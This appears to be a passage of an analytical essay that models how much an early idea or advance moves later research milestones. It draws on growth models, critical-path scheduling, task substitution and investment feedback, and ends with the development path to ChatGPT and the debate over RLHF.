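Suppose a field has ten ideas left to find, and a different group is looking for each one. Each group has a constant hazard rate, a, of 0.5 per year, so it takes two years on average, regardless of the other groups' progress. If an outsider finds one of the ideas, X, today, X arrives two years sooner on average. The other nine arrive when they would have anyway, because the search for them hasn't changed, so the pass-through from X to each of them is zero. The field ends up with the same ten ideas as in the baseline.

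Someone who only counts discoveries sees every date move. In the baseline, the ten groups have a combined hazard of 5 per year, so the first discovery takes 0.2 years on average. The nine remaining groups need another 0.22 years for the second, and so on, until the last group takes two years on its own. With N ideas, the expected date of the k-th discovery, whichever idea it is, is

(1/a) × [1/N + 1/(N−1) + … + 1/(N−k+1)]

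With X already found, the k-th discovery is the (k−1)-th among the other nine. The formula for its timing is the same but without the 1/N term, so the discovery comes 1/(aN) sooner. That is 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, for every k.

| Discovery | Baseline (years) | X found today (years) | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5th | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.20 |
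| 9th | 3.86 | 3.66 | 0.20 |
| 10th | 5.86 | 5.66 | 0.20 |

### Counted and named milestones

The ten weeks are an average over very different cases. The tenth discovery comes sooner only if X would have been the last idea found, which happens one time in ten, and the gain is then two years on average. The first discovery always comes sooner, but only by the 0.2 years it would have taken on average. The k-th date moves if X would have been found k-th or later, which has probability (N−k+1)/N. It then moves by the average gap before the k-th discovery, 1/(a(N−k+1)), so the expected shift is 1/(aN) for every k. With ten dates each moving by 0.2 years on average, the shifts add up to the two years that X gained.

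So a forecaster waiting for five of these ten problems to be solved should expect that to happen ten weeks sooner, while one waiting for a particular problem other than X should expect no change.

Data on totals can't show whether any particular idea other than X has moved. On average, the number of ideas found, A, grows at a rate of a(N−A), which depends on A but not on the date. Such an equation implies a pure shift, and the count does shift, even though only X has a new date.

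The other named ideas arrive slightly sooner if the people who were looking for X start to help with the rest. Suppose that after each discovery, including X, the researchers who were working on that idea spread themselves over the remaining ones, so the combined hazard stays at 5 per year and discoveries come 0.2 years apart on average. X would have arrived after 1.1 years on average, and finding it today brings each of the other nine ideas forward by 0.1 years, a pass-through of about 0.09. With a pool of 100 ideas, the pass-through would be about 0.01.

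### When only the best draw counts

The ten ideas above are equally useful, but many searches are for the best version of one thing. Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials for his light bulb filament and needed only one. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) builds a model of growth on searches like this to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant for four decades while research employment rose sixfold.

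In the model, each idea is a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques for making a product, and an idea is useful only if it beats every earlier draw. The working-paper version, Kortum's *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), shows that the I-th draw has a 1/I chance of doing so, whatever the distribution, because each of the I draws is equally likely to be the best. The first thousand draws therefore produce about 7.5 useful ideas on average, and the next thousand only about 0.7 more. As a result, research has to keep growing just to keep the flow of patents steady.

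Suppose researchers try 100 techniques a year, the best so far is at level 50, and each technique has a 1/q chance of reaching level q or higher. Reaching level 200 then takes two years on average, and reaching level 1,000 takes ten. Today, by luck, someone finds a technique at level 400.

| Level | Baseline wait | Wait after the lucky draw | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 year | None | 1 year |
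| 200 | 2 years | None | 2 years |
| 400 | 4 years | None | 4 years |
| 500 | 5 years | 5 years | None |
| 1,000 | 10 years | 10 years | None |

A lucky early find lets the field reach every level of performance up to that find's own sooner, but no level above it. If Edison had tried the winning filament first, he would have skipped thousands of tests, but a better filament would not have come any sooner.

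This contradicts what the growth equation predicts, even though Kortum's model produces that equation. If the chance of reaching level q is q^(−β), productivity follows an idea production function with λ equal to 1 and the same β. Applied to the lucky draw, the equation predicts that every level above 400 also arrives earlier. But in Kortum's model, progress depends on how many draws researchers have already made, and luck doesn't add to that number. The level of technology and the amount of past research usually rise together, so the same equation fits whichever of them drives progress. The two explanations give different predictions only when one rises without the other, as when an idea comes early.

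For simplicity, Kortum's model leaves out any effect of one discovery on later searches. He suggested letting successes create general knowledge that shifts the distribution of undiscovered techniques. Suppose the technique at level 400 reveals a principle that makes every later draw 10% better. Level 500 then comes about five months sooner, level 1,000 eleven months sooner and level 2,000 nearly two years sooner. The time saved grows with the level, so this is a speedup. If each new draw is instead a percentage improvement on the best existing technique, the lucky draw raises all the later ones, and the result is a shift.

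Which model fits AI methods better therefore depends on whether researchers build on the best existing method or start afresh. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, attributes most gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes that stack up, and few to breakthroughs such as the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Gains that stack are closer to percentage improvements than to Kortum's independent draws. His model fits better when a new design replaces an old one and the old one's refinements don't carry over.

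The model also fits poorly with the data it was built for. When Kortum chose parameters to match the growth of research and productivity, the model predicted more researchers than there actually were. With parameters that matched the number of researchers, industrial research explained only 10% to 20% of productivity growth.

### Ideas made from other ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, assumes the opposite, that researchers make new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. An idea then affects later discoveries by becoming an ingredient in them.

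*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example that starts with a hundred ideas, which make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs work, testing them all gives 49 new ideas, which form thousands of new pairs with each other and with the original hundred. The next round gives about 60 more. Growth is modest for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, and after six rounds there are 153 million untested pairs.

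Suppose each round takes a year and the field gets one of those first 49 ideas a round early. Researchers can combine it with the original hundred right away, which gives about one extra idea, and then use both in further pairs. After six rounds the field has about 1,350 more ideas than the baseline, a lead of 8%. But of the roughly 15,700 ideas that the baseline finds in its sixth round, only about 70 come a year earlier, and the rest come at the same time. Every untested pair includes at least one idea from the previous round, so researchers can't test it until they have that idea, even if they got the other one early.

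The explosion also has to stop because testing costs money. At $1 million a test, the whole American economy of 2020 could have paid for 21 million tests a year, enough for the 1.6 million pairs in the sixth round but not the 153 million in the seventh. Weitzman concluded that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth, since there are more than enough ideas to try. Once a field reaches that limit, an early idea only adds to the backlog of untested ideas. Researchers can choose to test its descendants sooner, but then they have to delay testing something else.

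Jones (2022) combines Weitzman's approach with Kortum's by treating every possible combination as a draw. He assumes very good draws are much rarer than in Kortum's version. If quality follows a normal distribution, as in the essay's example, one draw in two beats a level of 0, one in six beats a level of 1, and fewer than one in three million beats a level of 5. Growth continues because the number of combinations rises fast enough to make up for this rarity. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes. One more ingredient doubles that number and raises the likely best draw from about 4.8 to 4.9.

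An early ingredient in this model can therefore bring forward levels that it could never have reached by itself. The lead lasts only until people in the baseline history find the same ingredient, after which both histories have the same recipes. Jones also assumes that people can sort through the combinations without using any resources. According to the essay, this is unlikely to continue, since 266 ideas already have about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

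AI might help with the sorting, but it could also change which combinations people try. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, model firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is safer, and combining distant ones, which earns more if it works. AI makes distant combinations easier, so firms at first become more ambitious. But it also helps their rivals, who replace each innovation sooner, so past a certain level of automation firms may go back to small improvements.

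The evidence so far is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hao and colleagues in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by 4.6%. They also cite Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, increased basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures. An early AI tool may therefore move milestones near existing work more than distant ones, or the reverse, depending on the field.

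An early idea can even delay others if an AI system learns from its own discoveries. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) describes a loop in which a model generates candidate ideas, a checker accepts some, and developers retrain the model on those. Each round of retraining makes accepted ideas more likely to come up again. If each round multiplies the odds of an undiscovered idea, relative to an accepted one, by e^(−0.1), then after fifty rounds those odds are below 1% of their starting value, and there is a real chance that the system never finds the idea. In the paper's mathematical model, repeatedly pulling the system back towards a fixed starting distribution prevents early successes from crowding out other ideas.

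### Harder to find, finite, or capped

"Ideas are getting harder to find", "we are running out of ideas" and "progress will hit a ceiling" can each be true without the others, though people often treat them as one claim. They also have different consequences for an early idea.

Ideas can get harder to find without ever running out. In the lucky-draw example, each doubling of the level takes twice as long, but there is always a higher level. Avestimehr and colleagues reach a similar result for a pool in which a few ideas are easy to find and many more are very unlikely to turn up. If the chance of generating the j-th easiest idea is proportional to 1/j², ten times as many discoveries take about a hundred times as many attempts. Earlier results can still save work as ideas get harder to find, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out. For example, one advance might take ten months with earlier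 tools and fifteen without, and the next might take twenty with them and thirty without.

A finite pool can also run out without warning. When the searchers for each solved problem move to the remaining ones, all ten ideas in the first example arrive at a steady rate, one every 0.2 years. Research productivity looks constant for two years and then falls to zero.

A ceiling on how capable a system can get doesn't require a limited number of ideas. If each new idea closes half the remaining distance to some maximum, researchers can keep finding ideas forever without reaching it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that the power-law diminishing returns in the standard growth equations can never stop progress, so modellers have to add a ceiling separately, as *GATE* does for hardware and software efficiency.

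Ord lists several kinds of ceiling, many of which can move. An ideal silicon chip may perform far below what physics allows, and an ideal neural network may perform far below the best possible use of the same computation. Training data may lack the information required for some skills. The discovery of a new kind of chip or a new source of data would raise the ceiling.

The value of finding such a discovery early depends on how close the field is to its limit. Suppose capability is at 50, doubles every year, and can't exceed 100 until someone finds a particular idea, which would normally happen in two years. Without an early discovery, the field reaches 100 after one year and stays there for another. If someone finds the idea today, two years early, the field reaches every level above 100 one year sooner, so the pass-through is 0.5. If the field is already at 100, the pass-through is 1. If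 it is at 25, it needs two years to reach the limit, so finding the idea early gains nothing. This last case matches the view that chain-of-thought prompting had to wait for better models.

AI software may have a lot of room to improve. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models learn very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently than people, measured by the computation a brain uses by adulthood, and expects the limit to be far beyond the brain's efficiency. These estimates don't show how many ideas that improvement would take or whether current methods can achieve it.

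### Is research productivity falling at all?

Critics of Bloom and colleagues mostly accept their numbers but dispute the interpretation. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, quote the original paper's admission that a more accurate title might be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" and say they would object much less to that title. If the same researchers add the same amount to a crop's yield every year, its percentage growth falls, but it isn't obvious that ideas have become scarcer. An OECD summary of the debate identifies the choice between measuring percentage growth and absolute gains as the main point of dispute.

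Other economists think the problem lies in what happens after the discovery. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, studied American firms over four decades. The average number of patents per unit of research spending rose, and extra research yielded at least as many extra patents as before. Firms with faster patent growth had faster productivity growth, and that link held fairly steady. The decline was in the productivity growth that patents didn't explain. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

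This conflicts with the steep fall in patents per researcher that Kortum started from. The periods overlap only partly, and patents are a poor count of ideas because firms can become more or less willing to file them. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists at least five measures of research productivity that don't rise and fall together.

This dispute matters less for an early advance than its prominence suggests, because diminishing returns alone don't reduce how far ahead in time the advance puts the field. Evidence that the pool of ideas is finite, or that something has capped progress, would matter more.

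If finds keep repeating, the pool may be nearly empty. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, takes the share of finds that have turned up exactly once as the chance that the next find will be new. If independent teams report 100 finds and 60 of them turned up only once, about 60% of further finds should be new. If only five did, the pool looks almost used up. But Avestimehr and colleagues warn that this measures only the variety of what the current generator produces. An AI system that keeps proposing the same ideas may have a narrow range, and a different system or a person could still find many ideas it would never propose. Publication also distorts the estimate, as it distorts the gaps between discoveries.

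Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, looked for signs that ideas were running out in the abstracts of 7.2 million computer science papers. They counted a noun as an active idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without regular use. After AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that began the deep learning boom, the number of active ideas rose towards a higher ceiling, then fell modestly. After the transformer in 2017, it rose towards a still higher ceiling, then fell severely. They conclude that a dominant method raises the limit on ideas but then uses up the variety from which its successor would have come.

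If Lu and colleagues are right, the pool of ideas grows at some times but not at others, and an early breakthrough could also bring forward the shortage that follows it. But a noun that disappears from abstracts may only have gone out of fashion, and people can return to it. The counts for the latest years are also the least reliable, because a new term must last into a second year before it is counted. Lu and colleagues say they have too few years of data since large language models arrived to be sure of the latest downturn.

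A slowdown in AI research could also come from a shortage of computing power rather than a shortage of ideas. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that if many algorithms help only developers with enough computing power, limits on that power would make new gains harder to find as well as harder to use. A slowdown while chips were scarce would therefore fit either explanation. Adding chips would help tell the two apart, because it would revive progress only if there were still ideas for the chips to unlock.

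## Prerequisites and critical paths

If an algorithm is useless until there are enough chips to run it, then whatever the two make possible has two prerequisites, and its date depends on whichever arrives later. A prerequisite graph records all such relations in a field. It lists each step with the time it takes, and an arrow runs to that step from every other step that has to finish first. The dates then follow from two rules:

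start of a step = latest finish among its prerequisites

finish of a step = start + duration

The critical path is the chain of steps that sets a milestone's date, with each step starting as soon as the previous one ends. Any other step has slack, which is how long it can be delayed without delaying the milestone.

The method comes from planning large projects. In December 1956 the chemical company DuPont asked one of its engineers, Morgan Walker, to improve its construction schedules, and he turned to James Kelley, a mathematician at the computer maker Remington Rand. *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* (Kelley and Walker, 1959) reports that in their first live test, a $10 million chemical plant, only about 10% of the jobs were critical. Seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had missed three.

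The US Navy was solving the same problem for its Polaris missile. The U.S. Navy Special Projects Office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains that research is harder to schedule than construction because there is little past experience, so the planners asked engineers for three estimates of each step's duration instead of one. Kelley, Walker and Sayer (1989) recall in *The origins of CPM* that the Navy's team also came up with the name "critical path" for what Kelley and Walker had called the "main chain".

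### A worked graph

Suppose idea A takes 6 months and idea C takes 4 more months once A is done. Idea B proceeds separately. The milestone needs both B and C, plus 3 months to combine them. If A is finished 3 months early, C finishes in month 7 instead of month 10.

| Time B takes | Milestone in the baseline | Milestone with A early | Pass-through from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Month 15 | Month 15 | 0 |
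| 8 months | Month 13 | Month 11 | 2/3 |
| 5 months | Month 13 | Month 10 | 1 |

Suppose C needs both A and B, which are worked on in parallel, and A takes 10 months. If B takes 12 months, A already has two months of slack, so finding A sooner doesn't bring C forward. If B takes 8 months, finding A three months sooner brings C forward by only two months, because B then becomes the critical step.

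With B at 12 months, finding A three months early gains nothing, but finding it three months late uses up the two months of slack and delays the milestone by a month. So when a late discovery has held up a field, we can't conclude that an early one would have moved it forward.

If B takes exactly 10 months, it finishes at the same time as C. Bringing only A or only B forward by three months gains nothing, but bringing both forward by three months brings the milestone forward by three months. The bottleneck defence that Ngo objected to would then be true for the people working on A and for those working on B, yet together they would have sped up the field.

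The graph also leaves out who does the work. Kelley and Walker found that one schedule needed 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and that fitting the work to the staff lengthened the critical path by about 20%. If the people who finish A early can help with B, even the first row's pass-through is above zero.

### Uncertain durations

In research, nobody knows in advance which row of the table applies. If B is equally likely to take 5, 8 or 12 months, the three pass-throughs average 5/9, so bringing A forward by three months gains 1.7 months on average.

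For a very small advance, the pass-through is the chance that the step is on the critical path, called its criticality. Here A's criticality is 2/3, because A is critical unless B takes 12 months. *Sensitivity Analysis and Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Stochastic Activity Networks* (Wan, Fu and Marcus, 2021) builds on this result and on a formula for larger changes, which adds up the criticality over each slice of the advance. In the example, the first two months each count for 2/3 of a month. The third counts for only 1/3, because by then A is critical only if B takes 5 months. The total is again 1.7 months.

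Using average durations can give the wrong answer. Suppose B has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per month, so it takes ten months on average. B then has a 50% chance of being done by month 7 and a 63% chance by month 10, so A's early arrival gains about 1.7 months in expectation, a pass-through of 0.57. A schedule built from averages would have B and C finishing together and would show no gain.

The chance that a step is critical depends on how many chains of steps run side by side. Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022), in *Activity networks determine project performance*, studied 323 schedules from 77 construction projects, with between 100 and 16,000 activities each. Larger projects had a much smaller share of their activities on the critical path. By the fitted curve, a project with ten times as many activities has only about 1.6 times as many critical ones.

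They also found that delays often spread from activities off the critical path, because a long enough delay uses up the slack of the activities that follow. Gains don't spread this way, since a step with three prerequisites can start early only if all three finish early. If research resembles these projects, most small early advances would stop at the first step that was still waiting for another prerequisite. But a construction schedule has one goal, while a research field has many, so a step with slack for one milestone may be critical for another.

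### Alternative routes

So far every step has needed all its prerequisites. Möhring, Skutella and Stork (1999), in *Forcing Relations for AND/OR Precedence Constraints*, also allow for steps that need only one of several. *Parameterized complexity of scheduling unit-time jobs with generalized precedence constraints* (2025) gives the example of taking a product apart, where a mechanic might reach the same component from either side.

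Suppose C can start from either A or another idea, D, and A arrives in month 3 instead of month 6. If D would have arrived in month 4, C starts only one month sooner, a pass-through of 1/3. If D would have arrived in month 7, C starts the full three months sooner, a pass-through of 1, although never finding A would have delayed C by only one month.

Suppose any one of three ideas would be enough for the next step, and nobody knows which will come first. Each has a constant hazard that gives an average wait of six months, so the first arrives after two months on average. Finding one today brings that idea forward by six months but the next step by only two, so the pass-through is again 1/3. With n equally likely routes, it is 1/n.

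Funders sometimes create alternative routes on purpose. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force to develop competing designs when it wanted a large advance, didn't know which design was best and could build prototypes cheaply. Each design's early success matters less in a field that follows this advice.

### When inputs partly replace one another

In a prerequisite graph, no amount of A makes up for a missing B, but most research is more flexible than that. Better simulations, for example, can replace some experiments. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this middle ground. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.)

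He treats research as a large set of tasks, and the rate of progress depends on an average of what researchers achieve on each one. A parameter, θ, sets the kind of average:

rate of progress ∝ [average of (output on each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

If θ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a gain on one task fully makes up for a shortfall on another. As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the output of the worst-performed task. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the weakest tasks. If two equally important tasks both have an output of 1 and one of them improves without limit, the harmonic mean rises only from 1 to 2.

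Jones also lets the laboratory move its budget towards the tasks that hold it back. With a fixed budget and θ at −1, making some tasks g times more productive multiplies the rate of progress by

[1 − s × (1 − 1/√g)]^(−2)

where s is the share of spending that went to those tasks before the improvement.

| Improvement in the tasks | Tasks took 1/3 of spending | Tasks took 1/6 | Tasks took 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
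| 2 times | 1.23 | 1.11 | 1.03 |
| 10 times | 1.68 | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| 100 times | 2.04 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.11 |

The first two columns match cases Jones works out. Researchers' pay makes up about two thirds of research spending in the US and other rich countries. If AI took over half of the remaining third and became infinitely good at it, progress would be only 44% faster, because people, buildings and particle accelerators would be no more productive.

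The last column is closest to the case of a single early idea. Suppose a tool arrives two months early and makes one task, which accounts for 5% of spending, ten times more productive. For those two months, the field moves 7% faster than in the baseline. After that, the baseline has the tool too, so later milestones come only about four days sooner, a pass-through of 0.07. Outside growth would shrink this further.

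The results depend heavily on θ. Jones cites a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But the study compared people working together in teams, so it is indirect evidence about machines. Jones also points out that a computer can run in a minute a regression that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. Similarly, he says, AlphaFold transformed protein shape prediction without speeding up drug design very much.

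Moving money to the remaining tasks also has limits. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) considers the case where 10% of scientific work is insight that people must produce in sequence and AI makes the other 90% almost free. Progress then speeds up at most tenfold. With nine tenths of spending on the improved tasks, Jones's formula gives a hundredfold speedup, because the money saved pays for ten times as much of the remaining work. If that work must be done one step at a time, as in Soares's argument about serial time, extra money can't speed it up. In AI research the remaining constraint might be human labour, data or computing power for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues discuss.

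### Mapping real dependencies

To apply any of these models to a real field, we need to know which advances depended on which. Pessoa (2010), in *Modeling the Causal Structure of the History of Science*, tries to map these dependencies for nineteenth-century physics. He counts instruments and problems as "advances", as well as ideas, and links them by probabilities instead of fixed durations.

One of Pessoa's links runs from Isaac Newton's prism experiments, reported in 1672, to the discovery of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. William Wollaston found the lines in 1802, and Joseph Fraunhofer found them independently in 1814. Pessoa represents the wait by a probability curve centred on 1808 and bases its width on the gap between the two discoveries.

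That curve is probably much too narrow. Wollaston and Fraunhofer shared all the history up to 1802, including the quality of the available glass, so the twelve years between them don't show how much a century of physics might have varied. The link to Newton also assumes the answer to our question, because if the wait starts with his experiments, doing them ten years earlier brings the discovery of the dark lines forward by ten years. If the discovery depended on better glass instead, it would have come when it did.

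Pessoa's graph for another discovery, the principle of spectral reversal, has several routes. The principle holds that a gas which absorbs light strongly at certain wavelengths also emits strongly at them. Léon Foucault found it in 1848, Anders Ångström in 1853, Balfour Stewart in 1858 and Gustav Kirchhoff in 1859. Foucault and Kirchhoff both started from the odd fact that sodium gas makes certain dark lines in sunlight even darker. Stewart reached the principle by studying infrared radiation, and his work didn't depend on that observation. Four discoveries in eleven years by at least two routes suggest that losing any one of them would have delayed the principle by years rather than decades.

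Pessoa also counted four possible routes to early quantum theory and judged, "intuitively" by his own account, that physicists did not take the most probable one. Economic historians can make firmer estimates because they can price the alternatives. Pessoa cites Robert Fogel's calculation that if the US had used rivers and canals instead of railways, it would have reached its January 1890 national output only three months later.

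### From attention to ChatGPT

AI researchers often remove one component from a system and measure how much worse the system performs, which gives better evidence about dependencies than historians usually have. Their papers let us draw a rough graph of how OpenAI got to ChatGPT.

One branch starts with translation. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced a form of attention, which lets a network use whichever parts of a sentence are relevant. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which is built around attention and drops the older recurrent design. A recurrent network reads words one at a time, so its work is hard to spread over many chips.

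The next link was pre-training, in which a network first learns to predict text and only then learns specific tasks. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (Radford et al., 2018) introduced the first GPT model, a transformer trained this way. The model's average score fell by 14.8% without pre-training and by 5.6 points with a recurrent network in place of the transformer. So pre-training was needed, but the transformer was partly replaceable at that scale. Howard and Ruder had published a recurrent version in January 2018, five months before the GPT paper, so the field would have had the idea without Radford's team.

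The transformer was much harder to replace by 2020, when OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 14,000 times as much computation as the largest model in the 2017 transformer paper. Researchers did not build recurrent networks that could compete with transformers of moderate size until about 2023, after years of studying transformers.

The second branch is human feedback. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used people's comparisons of short clips of behavior to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They posted the paper on the same day as the transformer paper. By September 2019, OpenAI had applied the method to GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), combined the branches, and OpenAI trained ChatGPT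 in much the same way.

| Link | Needed for ChatGPT? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | The transformer consists largely of attention |
| Transformer | Probably, at GPT-3's scale | A recurrent network did worse in 2018, and competitive ones came years later |
| Pre-training | Yes, but several teams had the idea | Scores fell without it, and others published versions in 2018 |
| Computing power | Yes | GPT-3 needed about 14,000 times as much as the 2017 model |
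| Human comparisons | Disputed | People preferred models trained this way to those trained only on examples |
| The particular reinforcement learning algorithm | No | The 2017 feedback experiments used two older ones |

Removing a component shows how much worse a system gets when nothing better takes its place. It can't show what substitutes people would have found if they had been forced to look, so the table probably overstates how many links were needed. The row on human comparisons also can't settle the argument between Christiano and his critic, because although examples alone gave a worse model than examples plus comparisons, nobody measured whether the worse model would have been good enough to make a popular product.

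OpenAI had human feedback working on a language model eight months before it published GPT-3, and it drew most of InstructGPT's training prompts from customers using its models online. Work on InstructGPT therefore couldn't have started much earlier, even if the 2017 paper had appeared sooner. The first feedback experiments probably had slack, so running them six months earlier would have done little to bring ChatGPT forward. Applying feedback to GPT-3, between 2020 and early 2022, looks much closer to the critical path. But publication dates don't show how much the earlier experiments shortened that later work. If they saved OpenAI months of trial and error, an earlier start might have saved more.

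## Investment and talent drawn in by an early advance

The first human-feedback experiments may have done little to make ChatGPT arrive sooner, but ChatGPT itself had an effect that a prerequisite graph leaves out. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used it in January 2023, two months after its launch, and Google and Microsoft were soon racing to build rival products. An early success can speed up a field even if no later idea builds on it. It changes what people think the technology can do, which attracts money and researchers, and the newcomers find ideas sooner than the field would have found them otherwise.

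How far later milestones move depends on what investors would otherwise have done with the money. Suppose a field has a constant research budget and progresses at a rate proportional to it, until a demonstration persuades investors to raise the budget by 10%.

| Baseline wait for the milestone | The rise lasts | Investors would have made the same rise a year later | The rise ends after a year | After a year, two years at 10% below the old budget |
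|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 33 days sooner | 33 days sooner | 33 days sooner | 33 days sooner |
| 2 years | 66 days sooner | 33 days sooner | 37 days sooner | No change |
| 5 years | 166 days sooner | 33 days sooner | 37 days sooner | 37 days later |
| 10 years | 332 days sooner | 33 days sooner | 37 days sooner | 37 days later |

Only a lasting rise in investment and talent produces a speedup. If the money was coming anyway, the demonstration gives the field a one-time gain of about a month. A temporary rise also leaves a permanent gain, because the field keeps the discoveries made with the extra money, unless a long enough slump follows and turns the gain into a loss.

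### Booms that overshoot

Such slumps have happened before, after canal and railway companies built far too much in the nineteenth century and after telecoms companies laid "dark fibre" in the 1990s that nobody used. The Federal Reserve economist Geng Li (2026), in *Do Major Technology Advancements Lead to Overinvestment?*, models how overinvestment can happen even when investors behave rationally.

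In Li's model, investors know that a major technology has arrived but not how much it can raise productivity, so they learn by building. As long as they have too little capital to use the technology fully, output rises in proportion to the capital they add. When output falls short, they learn that they have passed the limit and already own too much capital. Every year without a shortfall is evidence that the technology is bigger than they knew, which can lead them to invest more. Investment accelerates if the risk of hitting the limit falls fast enough. For example, once the technology has proved twice as large, the risk at the next small step must be less than half what it was.

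In one of Li's calculations, the boom lasts nine years before it overshoots. American investment in equipment and intellectual property peaked at 11.5% of GDP in 2000 and was only slightly lower in early 2026, after a sharp rise that Li attributes largely to AI. Li says a new boom may or may not end the same way.

Total investment in this boom depends on the size of the technology, not on when the boom starts. An early success that started it three months sooner would bring the investment and the overshoot forward by three months without adding to the total.

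### When ideas and money feed each other

So far the money has responded once. In practice, new ideas attract money, the money pays for more ideas, and those attract more money. The simplest model of this loop has two stocks, the knowledge stock A and the capital K that funds research:

A′ = bK and K′ = cA

A′ and K′ are the yearly increases in each stock, and b and c are constants. Left alone, both stocks settle into growth at the same rate, g = √(bc). If we set g to 0.7 a year, both double about once a year.

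Now suppose a lucky discovery raises A by 10% and leaves K unchanged. To find the long-run effect, we need the combination of the two stocks that always grows at exactly g. That combination is A + (b/g)K, because its yearly increase is

bK + (bc/g)A = g × [A + (b/g)K]

On the baseline path, the two terms in the combination are equal, so raising A by 10% raises the total by 5%. In the long run, both stocks therefore end up 5% above their old paths. The ratio of knowledge to its baseline is 1.05 + 0.05e^(−2gt).

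The discovery initially moves the field ahead by ln(1.1)/0.7 years, or about seven weeks. In the long run the gain is ln(1.05)/0.7 years, or 3.6 weeks, so about half of the initial gain lasts.

| Time since the gain | Knowledge up 10% | Capital up 10% | Both up 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 7.1 weeks | 0 | 7.1 weeks |
| 6 months | 5.4 weeks | 1.9 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| 1 year | 4.5 weeks | 2.8 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
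| 2 years | 3.9 weeks | 3.4 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| 5 years | 3.6 weeks | 3.6 weeks | 7.1 weeks |

An early advance gives the field the knowledge it would otherwise have had seven weeks later, but the field still has only today's money. Part of the gain therefore disappears, as in the version of Kremer's model where population lags behind technology. A full seven-week shift requires knowledge and money to jump together.

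Hype about a discovery can raise capital by a much larger percentage than the discovery raises knowledge. If a discovery adds 2% to knowledge, worth ten days of progress, and leads investors to add 20% to capital, the long-run path rises by 11%. Distant milestones then arrive 54 days sooner, a pass-through of more than five. The gain is this large only if the money would not have come later anyway and investors don't withdraw it.

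Capital also wears out, so the capital stock depends more on recent knowledge and less on old decisions, and slightly more of a gain in knowledge lasts. If 30% of capital wore out every year and the growth rate stayed at 0.7, the lasting part would be 4.3 weeks instead of 3.6.

K can also stand for people, who respond more slowly than money but may stay longer. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT at OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that GPT-2 had not fully convinced him that language models would revolutionise everything. He switched himself and his team to language models only after GPT-3. If GPT-3 had come six months later, that team would probably have started later too.

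### Ten billion dollars

Christiano and Habryka argued about the size of this effect in early 2023. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI capabilities by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and by raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited most of this increase to RLHF, a method of training models on human comparisons that Christiano had helped develop, because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

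Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk to ordinary users instead of developers, had made it easy to try, and had released it when few people knew how good language models had become. He therefore expected a simpler training method would have done about as well. One commenter disagreed. He had tested an earlier OpenAI model, trained without reinforcement learning, and found its dialogue unimpressive, whereas he found ChatGPT's clearly better on the day of release.

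Schulman's account suggests that the particular method used to train ChatGPT was replaceable, but that the simplest substitute probably wasn't good enough. Asked whether an outsider could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public tools, he said that someone with access to the underlying model, GPT-3.5, could have come fairly close without reinforcement learning. One round of training on human-written examples would not have been enough, however. People would have had to correct the model's own answers over several rounds, which he described as looking a bit more like reinforcement learning.

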